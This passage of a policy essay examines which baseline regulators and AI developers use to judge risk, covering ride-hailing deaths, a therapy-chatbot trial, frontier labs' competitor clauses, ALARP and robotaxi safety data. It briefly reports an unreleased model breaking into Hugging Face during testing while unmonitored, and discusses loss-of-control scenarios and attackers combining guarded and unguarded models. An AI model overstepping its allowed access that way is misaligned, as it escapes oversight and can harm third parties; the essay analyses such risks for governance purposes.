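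Ride-hailing services reached different cities at different times, so the researchers could use cities the services had not yet reached to estimate what would have happened anyway. They used data on large US cities from 2001 to 2016 and examined the eight quarters before and after ride-hailing arrived, according to Insurance Journal's *Ridehailing Blamed for Rise in Traffic Congestion, Deaths* (2019). Deaths rose among both pedestrians and people in vehicles. Driving on main roads, fuel consumption, traffic delays and new car registrations also increased.

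These effects were larger in cities where more people had used transit and carpools, as the volume and substitution argument implies. The increase in deaths also persisted after the researchers accounted for the spread of smartphones. But Uber and Lyft did not choose cities at random. If they went first to places where nightlife and traffic were already growing, some of the increase would have happened without them. Economists also still dispute the overall effect on deaths. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis, using data on the number of Uber trips in each area, found that ride-hailing reduced road deaths, especially on nights and weekends, when drunk driving is common.

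For robotaxis, the study by Barrios and colleagues is better evidence about traffic volume than about total harm. Robotaxis could draw as many people from transit as Uber did and still reduce deaths if they crash much less often. But a regulator who looks only at crashes per mile would miss the kind of additional driving the study found.

### When the alternative is no treatment

In mental health care, the no-deployment baseline often makes approval easier, because many people who need treatment don't get it. For example, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, in a 2025 trial reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Within each of these groups,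 they randomly assigned people to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot's users did better than people on the waiting list on all three kinds of symptoms. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions among Therabot's users of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in symptoms of anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These reductions include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot, so its benefit is the difference in improvement between its users and the people on the waiting list.

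A waiting list is a reasonable stand-in for having no service, and the trial is good evidence that people who would otherwise have waited were better off with Therabot. For this comparison, it doesn't matter whether they improved because of the therapeutic content or because they expected to improve and enjoyed the attention, since a world without the chatbot would lack all of these benefits.

Even so, being on a waiting list can differ from life without the product. People who expect treatment in a few weeks may put off looking for help elsewhere, which makes the chatbot look better than it is. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they rated their own symptoms.

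The trial cannot show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because none of the participants received traditional outpatient therapy as part of it. Dartmouth reports that the improvements were "comparable to what is reported for traditional outpatient therapy", but that comparison is with other studies, whose patients may have been more or less ill. To show non-inferiority, a trial would need a group treated by therapists.

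A trial of 210 people is also too small to reveal much about rare harms. If about 105 of them used Therabot and none were seriously harmed, the trial would rule out only rates of serious harm above about 3%, by the rule of three. The researchers concluded that AI therapy still critically needs oversight by clinicians.

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about products of this kind in November 2025. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health. Its briefing, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), explains that trials in this field typically use a sham or an active control because so many patients improve on a placebo. A sham app resembles the real one and takes as much of the patient's time, but lacks the therapeutic element.

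The committee considered an imaginary patient with depression who had consistently refused therapy but was willing to try a chatbot. It saw a probable benefit in earlier and broader access to therapy, especially in rural and other under-resourced areas. It also felt waiting lists "may not be ideal controls", according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). For versions that diagnose and treat patients without a clinician, members discussed whether trials should show that the chatbot performs as well as a device with human involvement.

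The committee's doubts about waiting lists make sense if the aim is to find out whether the therapy itself works. Patients and insurers have good reason to want to know that, and a chatbot no better than a sham could be replaced by something cheaper and less risky. But the imaginary patient would not have used a sham app. For someone who refuses therapy, the no-deployment baseline is whatever they do now, which may be medication, talking to friends or nothing. A trial could measure that baseline by letting the control group seek any help they liked, without promising them the chatbot later.

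Many people in such a control group would probably turn to a general-purpose chatbot. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chairperson said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. That limit was sensible for a meeting about medical devices, but it left out one of the most likely alternatives.

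### Does this baseline approve poor services?

Where the existing service is bad or absent, almost anything can be an improvement. A chatbot that no regulator would accept in a city with many therapists could pass in a district with none, and people who already have the worst care would get the weakest protection. The baseline also rewards neglect, because a health authority that closes its night-time nurse line makes the chatbot easier to approve the following year. For a similar reason, French tramway engineers don't count the safety gained when people give up their cars.

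The usual reply is that people also die when a regulator refuses a deployment. Suppose that in a district with no service, 20 in every 10,000 patients come to serious harm each year, and that a mediocre chatbot would reduce this to 12. If a regulator refuses the chatbot because a good nurse line would reduce the number to 8, but nobody sets up a nurse line, eight more people in every 10,000 are seriously harmed each year than if the chatbot had been approved. Nobody will report these cases as the result of the regulator's decision, whereas newspapers may report a death after bad advice from an approved chatbot. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious, and the no-deployment baseline corrects for it.

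This reply is convincing if the district will go on having no service. But suppose it would have opened the nurse line in three years, and that the chatbot's arrival persuades the authority to cancel the plan. Over ten years, the number seriously harmed per 10,000 annual patients would be:

- without the chatbot: 3 × 20 + 7 × 8 = 116
- with the chatbot: 10 × 12 = 120

The chatbot does much better than the present situation over three years, but slightly worse than the no-deployment baseline over ten. A regulator who took today's lack of service as the baseline would miss the ten-year shortfall. It would be best to use the chatbot for three years and then open the nurse line anyway, which would reduce the total to 92. An approval that expires after three years could help if the authority keeps its plan to open the line and the regulator is willing to withdraw a service patients have come to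 depend on.

The regulator could also limit the chatbot to people who have no alternative. The FDA's hypothetical device was for adults "not currently engaged in therapy" and required a prescription. Such limits are harder to enforce for a free app that anyone can download. In the example, a patient who switches from a nurse line to the chatbot faces 4 more chances in 10,000 of serious harm, while a patient who had no service faces 8 fewer. The added risk to two patients who switch therefore cancels the benefit to one who had no service.

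Even when total harm falls, different people may bear it. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist while carrying a passenger who would otherwise have taken the train. The cyclist has gained nothing from the drunk drivers the robotaxi kept off the road elsewhere. Under the no-deployment baseline these harms are interchangeable, so the baseline needs a second rule, like the British draft's principle on risk to particular groups.

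The case for this baseline is strongest when there is clearly no alternative to the deployment and is unlikely to be one later. It is weaker when the forecast of the world without the deployment comes from an applicant who gains by making that world look bleak, as when a developer of frontier models argues that criminals could get equivalent help elsewhere.

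## Should the baseline include AI models that others have already released?

Suppose a frontier developer's new model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and the developer points out that a rival's model, which anyone can download, would help just as much. The new model adds a lot of risk compared with a pre-AI baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, because the terrorist would otherwise have had only search engines, textbooks and much weaker chatbots. It adds almost no risk compared with a post-AI baseline, which includes the rival's model.

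Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline applied. Alaga and Chen worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because each model could then look like a safe addition while the models' combined risk became unacceptable.

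Suppose the risk of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year without modern AI, and each new model adds 0.2 percentage points. A rule that lets each model add up to 0.25 points to a post-AI baseline would permit all of them, and after ten models the risk would be 3% a year. A rule that allows a total increase of 1 point above the pre-AI baseline would block the sixth model. Risk can drift upward in the same way when a developer compares each model with its own predecessor, but a post-AI baseline can rise because of other developers' models.

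For a single release, the post-AI baseline is still arguably the right one. It is literally the no-deployment baseline, because the rival's model will be available whether or not the new one is released. If a start-up wants to release a model weaker than several free ones, a regulator who blocks it for being more helpful than the tools of 2023 protects almost nobody. The pre-AI baseline is better for judging how much danger the whole industry has added.

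Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they use, be more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Making the baseline clear takes almost no effort, but preparing to reduce the aggregate risk is much harder because no single developer controls it.

The choice matters even more for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without large language models, and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. No AI model could escape its developer before capable models existed. Marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline therefore equals absolute risk, and a developer can subtract existing risk only if the baseline includes AI models that others have already released.

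### Six policies in October 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Developer and date of policy | Rule | What a rival's model could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures | Safeguards |
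| OpenAI, April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards after confirming that another developer had a highly capable system without comparable ones | Safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | Security against theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | Counts a model as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether the model counts as dangerous |
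| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weights models | Whether the model counts as dangerous |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Looks for material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Possibly whether the model counts as dangerous |

(Open-weights models are those whose parameters anyone can download.)

Anthropic and OpenAI first decided whether a model was dangerous and then allowed themselves to relax the safeguards. At Meta and Microsoft, a rival's model could affect whether the company classifies its own model as dangerous. This is harder for outsiders to notice, because a company that never classifies its model as dangerous has no safeguard to relax and nothing to announce. Amazon gives internet search as its example of an existing tool, but its wording could also cover other companies' AI models.

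Most of these clauses were new. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework had no such provision. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In September 2025, it removed a line under which its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

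Anthropic's clause also applied when a competitor was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 about counting models that competitors are expected to build, since each company might then act recklessly partly because it expected the others to. OpenAI's clause avoids this problem by requiring the company to "rigorously confirm" that the rival's system already exists.

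OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both kinds of baseline. To decide whether a model has a "High" biological or chemical capability, the company asks whether the model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. But when OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from other developers' models. The advantage of this division is that a model still counts as dangerous after competitors catch up with it, so the company at least has to explain why weaker safeguards are enough.

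### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer contains the clause about lowering safeguards. Removing the clause did not make the policy stricter, because it was an exception to a promise about safeguards, and the company has now withdrawn much of that promise. Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take regardless of competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, and explains that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

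Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. It describes its previous policy as a commitment to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did, but that policy had a clause that let it respond to them.

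The new policy sets rules for when Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high but justifies going ahead partly because its own models add relatively little. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument is a major part of the justification, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. These rules provide some of the transparency that Alaga and Chen want, though the people deciding still belong to the company or its governing bodies.

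In an appendix, some of Anthropic's commitments on "highly capable" models depend on its competitors. These are models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. A single careless competitor can remove this second commitment, and the appendix has no corresponding commitment for that case, although Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

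For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a pre-AI baseline. The threshold covers a model that lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre where Williams and her colleagues work, welcomes the new risk reports and prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new policy, rather than a new model, would then start the race to the bottom that Anthropic hopes to avoid.

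OpenAI has changed less so far. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document keeps the 2021 baseline for its middle tier of chemical and biological risk. Its lowest tier, for models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", has no baseline date. Search engines now give AI-written answers, so a model could fit the lowest tier by today's standards and the middle tier by those of 2021.

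OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. The competitor clause in the 2025 version covers Critical capabilities as well as High ones, so it matters a good deal whether the rewrite keeps that clause.

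### The European exemption for security

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats protection against theft separately from other safeguards. A developer need not meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

This is probably the best use of a post-AI baseline. A stolen model and a downloaded one are close substitutes, since the thief can run either without its developer's supervision. But a model that is worse overall may still be better at one dangerous task, so the comparison should cover each dangerous capability separately. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether the code permits comparison with competitors for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

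### The developers' argument at its strongest

Suppose 100 people would try to use a developer's model to plan an attack. Without AI, 1% of them would succeed, and with an unguarded model 5% would. If no other such model exists, a safeguard that blocks all 100 prevents four attacks. If an equally capable, unguarded model is available and everyone switches to it, the safeguard prevents none. More generally:

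Attacks prevented = *n* × (1 − *q*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *n* is the number of would-be attackers, *q* is the share who switch when the safeguard blocks them, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are their chances of success with and without a capable model.

Safeguards also have drawbacks. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will block some vaccine researchers too, and the engineers who maintain it could be working on something more useful. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. If such drawbacks push customers towards a less careful rival, strict safeguards could increase total harm, because more people would use the unguarded model.

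A company can therefore have good reason to ask what one more safeguard would achieve. If attackers can avoid a safeguard by downloading another model for free, spending money on it protects the developer's reputation more than the public. Williams and colleagues agree that this reasoning is intuitively sensible, but they dispute whether companies can show that the conditions for it hold.

### Will attackers switch?

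For *q* to be close to 1, attackers must know about the other model and find it easy to use. But an attacker may choose a famous model over an obscure one that would help more, and developers often don't publicise dangerous capabilities. A downloadable model may also need expensive hardware and technical skill that the attacker lacks. If the famous model's developer removes its safeguards, the attacker no longer has to find the obscure model or learn to run it.

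In the example, if 95 of the 100 attackers switch, the safeguard still prevents 0.2 attacks on average. If only 70 switch, it prevents 1.2. A safeguard that has lost 95% of its value may still be worth keeping if the harm is catastrophic. If each attack would kill 1,000 people, preventing 0.2 attacks saves 200 lives on average.

The formula also assumes that a second unguarded model is of no use to someone who already has one. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because two models may have different strengths. Imagine an attack with two difficult steps. The first model gets an attacker through step one 90% of the time and step two 10% of the time, and the second model does the reverse. Either model alone gives the attacker a 9% chance of completing both steps:

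0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

An attacker who can use both has an 81% chance:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The two models might have the same overall benchmark score, so a company that compared only those scores would conclude that releasing the second model without safeguards added no risk.

In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that attackers can misuse a guarded model by combining it with an unguarded one. They can give the hard but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong, guarded model and the openly harmful parts to a weak, unguarded one. A rival's unguarded model may therefore be a reason for a developer to strengthen its own safeguards.

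The developer first has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well guarded. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them, and it knew much less about its competitors' models. Public benchmark results may be incomplete, measured by different methods or exaggerated, and companies keep some safeguards secret. An outsider who sees a rival's model answer a dangerous question may not know that the rival monitors accounts and bans people who ask such questions.

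These errors are likely to lean one way, because a company under commercial pressure has reasons to overrate both its competitor's capabilities and its own safeguards. Direct testing would help, and willing developers can cooperate on it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they evaluated each other's models in 2025. But a company that refuses to cooperate is also more likely to have weak safeguards.

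### Accidents and loss of control

A terrorist may try another model if the first refuses to help, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain, or confides in it while suicidal, usually isn't looking for the model with the weakest safeguards. The developers' argument therefore fails for most accidents, which harm whoever happens to be using the model.

Suppose one company's chatbot has no safeguards and seriously injures one in 100,000 users a year, while a second company's chatbot has safeguards and seriously injures one in a million. The first has 10 million users and the second has 100 million, so each causes 100 serious injuries a year. If the second company removes its safeguards and its injury rate rises to the first company's, its chatbot will cause 1,000 a year. The total will rise from 200 to 1,100, even though the second chatbot will be no more dangerous to each user than the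 first already is.

For loss of control, each model is a separate source of danger. If one carelessly guarded model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, two independent ones have a combined chance of almost 2%, and ten have about 9.6%:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

The models may not be independent. Developers use similar methods, so their models may share a flaw, in which case the combined chance would rise more slowly. It could also rise faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies or amplify one another's harmful behaviour.

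During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. If a competitor also failed to monitor its models, OpenAI's monitoring since the incident would be just as useful for preventing break-ins by OpenAI's own models.

### Racing to the bottom, or drifting there

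A clause that lets companies weaken their safeguards to match a competitor's gives the least careful developer influence over all the others. For example, three equally capable models might have safeguards that block 95%, 90% and 40% of dangerous requests. If the first two developers may match the third, its decision to save money on safeguards could soon bring all three down to 40%. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

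OpenAI's clause is meant to prevent such a race. The company may lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and it publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. If every careful developer followed the same rule, competition among them could not push their safeguards below the careless developer's.

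But they could all end up just above it. OpenAI does not state how much more protective its safeguards must be, so blocking 41% of dangerous requests would satisfy that condition in the example. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a large drop, because some attackers won't switch. The protection therefore depends on the company's estimate of how many attackers will switch, and the company makes that estimate when it has the most to gain from a high number.

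Standards can also decline without any dramatic defection. Suppose ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% a month. Each can accurately call its own contribution small, since by itself it would raise the risk by about 13% in a year. Together they more than triple it:

1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3

A company can also split one unacceptable increase in risk into several acceptable ones by releasing intermediate models. Critics of marginal risk point out that limiting the size of each step does little without also limiting how quickly a company may take the next one.

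Open-weights models make this worse because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so each release permanently raises a post-AI baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models, rather than with the web, can be valuable, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It calls comparison with a developer's previous open-weights release "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

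Meta considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold, and other developers count Meta's models in their baselines. A model that Meta released because the benefits seemed to justify the risk could therefore lead another company to weaken its safeguards on a product with fewer benefits.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk and is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This is a reasonable way to set priorities if "existing tools" means search engines. If it includes every AI model already released, the frameworks could stop covering a risk just as it became widespread. The Forum has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". Ziosi and colleagues contrast frontier AI with most mature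 safety-critical industries, which use a stable baseline to judge whether a system is acceptable.

### When everyone could say the harm would have happened anyway

Even when the developers' argument is correct about a single safeguard, it has an odd consequence if two companies both rely on it. Suppose their models are equally capable, and a terrorist could build a weapon with either one. Each company can say that its safeguards would make no difference because the terrorist could use the other's model. If both leave out safeguards for this reason, neither seems to be at fault for an attack that either could have helped prevent.

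Philosophers call such harm overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. It is a standard problem for the counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed the victim, so the account implies that neither person did any harm. Parfit answers that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Neil Feit similarly argues that events can harm someone jointly even if none of them does so individually.

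Williams and colleagues give a legal version. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, since exposure at the other four was more than enough. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every operator liable, because they do not require that the worker would have stayed healthy "but for" one defendant's conduct. AI companies might face similar claims where several models contribute to an injury. A company that had recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards would also have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.

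Meta's threshold in October 2025 was a "but for" test of the kind those courts abandon. Read literally, it treated a model as critical only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model." If two models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither would meet that condition. A second dangerous model would thus make the first one count as less dangerous.

The AI case often differs from the two bullets because a terrorist who gets instructions from one model may never open the other. The first model then contributed to the attack, while the second was only a backup. Most people would not excuse a getaway driver because another driver was waiting round the corner. Unlike the driver, the developer of the model that the terrorist used didn't intend the crime, but it is in a similar position if it knew of the danger and removed a safeguard.

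Some critics object that there are only about three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk is still between a third and a tenth of the total. They argue that if the total is a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is unacceptable. Their arithmetic is roughly right when the risks are small and independent. For example, if three developers each pose a 1% risk, the total is 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points of that.

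It fails when the risks are large, as a reader showed in an online debate about marginal risk. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its developer has made it safe, in which case it prevents later disasters. The probability of catastrophe is:

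- with one developer: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%
- with two: 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 86.4%
- with three: 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28%

A third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk. Each of the three can use the other two as its baseline and claim responsibility for only that increase. Their claims add up to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of the risk unassigned. An equal split would assign each developer 29.76 points. A company's marginal risk looks smaller when its competitors are more dangerous, even if its own conduct has not changed.

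The calculation leaves out two things that matter to the decision. A third competitor may make the other two hurry, which would raise the marginal figure. And if the three could agree to stop, they would remove the whole 89.28%, but each overlooks this option when it treats the others' behaviour as fixed.

A company that cannot influence its competitors may still be right that one safeguard will prevent little harm. Parfit's principle explains why the company can share responsibility, but it doesn't make the safeguard more effective. A regulator, however, can apply a rule to every developer at once. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". No regulator can control models that people have already downloaded, so their risks are unavoidable and belong in its baseline. But a regulator with authority over a company can require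 it to withdraw models still running on its servers or give them better safeguards, so the regulator need not treat those models' risks as unavoidable.

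## Should a new system have to match the best available practice?

A regulator with authority over a whole industry could require each new system to be as safe as the best available practice, not merely safer than what people do now. How strict this rule is depends on what "best" means.

"Best available practice" can mean the best that an organisation can provide at reasonable cost, the best in use anywhere, or the best yet shown in research. In the earlier triage example, the new model made 15 serious errors per 10,000 cases and best available practice made 10. Suppose the lower rate comes from a service in which a nurse checks the model's doubtful cases, and that two safer but more expensive arrangements exist.

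| Meaning of "best" | Triage service | Serious errors per 10,000 | Extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible at reasonable cost | The model, with a nurse checking doubtful cases | 10 | £4 |
| In use anywhere | A foreign service in which a doctor speaks to every patient | 8 | £24 |
| Shown in research | A trial in which two specialists reviewed every case | 5 | £300 |

A system that made 9 errors would be safer than the nurse-checked service but less safe than the doctors or the specialists. The research result is the weakest basis for a rule, because trials often have unusually motivated staff, which a health service may not be able to match.

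### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law takes cost into account by requiring employers to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this law in many workplaces, quotes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. Under that definition, an employer may leave out a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

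Suppose each serious triage error counts as a loss of £50,000. For every 10,000 cases:

- Adding the nurse costs £40,000 and prevents 5 errors, worth £250,000. The measure is clearly worthwhile.
- Using a doctor instead costs another £200,000 and prevents 2 more errors, worth £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject this, but HSE's test might require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not obviously a gross disproportion.
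- Using two specialists instead of the doctor costs another £2.76 million and prevents 3 more errors, worth £150,000. The cost is 18 times the benefit, so an employer could probably refuse.

HSE has no formula for deciding when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, but it expects employers to accept a larger disproportion where the initial risk is larger.

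Inspectors seldom need this calculation. They usually compare an employer's precautions with "good practice", meaning standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) distinguishes this from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. A stricter standard does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. Designers of new installations must start from current good practice and should then look for further reasonable measures. The owner of an old plant may not have to bring it fully up to date.

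An employer who departs from recognised good practice has to show that the risk will be no greater than if they had followed it. This "no less safe" test may be the most workable form of the best-practice baseline for AI, because the regulator has already judged that others can reasonably meet the standard and nobody has to search the world for the safest service. For a new technology there may be no relevant good practice, and the employer then has to weigh risk against cost directly.

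The HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* also rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". Low cost is often the main reason to adopt an AI system. A triage model that is slightly more dangerous than nurses could pass a non-inferiority test with a 10% margin, but an employer who could reasonably keep the nurses would struggle to justify the switch under ALARP.

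### The best proven treatment

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last amended in 2024, requires medical researchers to test a new intervention against the "best proven intervention(s)". They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven intervention exists. They may also do so for compelling scientific reasons, provided that missing the best proven treatment does not expose participants to additional risks of serious or irreversible harm. Proven treatments for depression exist, so a trial that keeps depressed people on a waiting list, as the Therabot trial did, needs compelling scientific reasons and must meet the same limit on harm.

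The rule protects people in trials and does not determine what regulators approve. A drug that does worse than the best proven treatment may still be useful if it is cheaper or suits patients who cannot take the better one.

Researchers have long disagreed about how absolute the rule should be. *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials* traces its wording from 1975, when the Declaration of Helsinki promised every trial patient the "best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". The 2000 version allowed placebos only where no proven treatment existed, but after objections the World Medical Association widened the exceptions in 2002. Researchers also disagree about where the best treatment has to be available. *Ethics of conducting research in conflict settings* describes countries where the international gold standard will be unattainable for many years. According to *Can context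 justify an ethical double standard for clinical research*, bodies including the Nuffield Council on Bioethics rejected an absolute rule. Researchers testing an AI triage service in a district without nurses would face the same problem, since the best proven alternative might exist only in the capital.

### A reasonable alternative design

American product liability law applies a best-practice test after someone gets hurt. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out an influential version, though states differ in how far they follow it. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The injured person generally has to show that the manufacturer could have adopted the alternative at the time of sale. If an expert can show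 that the alternative was practical, nobody needs to have sold it or built a prototype. An alternative does not count if it would have introduced equal or greater dangers.

Under this test, a good average record is not a complete defence. Suppose a company's robotaxis crash 80% less often than human drivers but sometimes drive into floodwater, and a cheap software change would have prevented this. An injured passenger can argue that the company should have made the change, however many crashes its cars avoided elsewhere. The burden of proof differs from Britain's, where the employer has to justify leaving out a safety measure.

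### Raising the baseline for robotaxis

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared the same robotaxis with two human baselines, one stricter than the other. They used liability claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis, and drew the human baselines from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles (Waymo, 2024). The stricter baseline consists of recent human-driven cars with driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking.

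| Baseline | Reduction in property damage claims | Reduction in bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Recent cars with driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

The gap is only two percentage points, which may suggest that driver assistance hardly matters. But the robotaxis had 8% as many injury claims per mile as all cars and 10% as many as recent cars. The recent cars therefore had about 80% as many claims as the average:

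0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8

The stricter baseline, recent human-driven cars, was about a fifth lower than the average for all human-driven cars. That makes little difference to a robotaxi with 92% fewer claims than the average, but it would make a big difference to one with a smaller advantage. A robotaxi with 15% fewer claims than all human-driven cars would have about 6% more than the recent ones.

The data may also understate the gap, because the overall average includes the recent cars and because liability claims, which mostly concern harm to other people, miss much of the protection that newer cars give their own occupants. The robotaxis' claim rate is uncertain too. They had only two bodily injury claims, against about 26 expected from human drivers, so the true reduction relative to the average could plausibly be between about 72% and 99%.

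Some critics want a much higher standard. In April 2026 a Waymo policy manager told Streetsblog (2026) that the company compares its cars with "the average driver in those cities". In July, Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) called "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard", though it reported a study that found 68% fewer crashes. It recommended public transit instead, citing the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders.

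American driving is also a low bar by international standards. In 2023, the United States had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and Great Britain had about 0.5, according to official figures. A fleet with a death rate 40% below the American average would still be more dangerous than ordinary British driving, although differences in roads and traffic explain part of the gap. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argued that better vehicles, roads, regulation and policy could bring deaths close to zero without any AI.

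These are good criticisms of American transport policy, but they are less useful to an official deciding on one robotaxi permit, because refusing the permit would not give the city a tram network. They matter for the permit mainly if robotaxis would lead the city to cut its buses.

### When the best alternative is a person using AI

A human driver with automatic emergency braking is a simple example of a person assisted by a machine. In office and clinical work, an AI model that could replace a person can often advise them instead, and comparing the model with unaided people leaves this option out.

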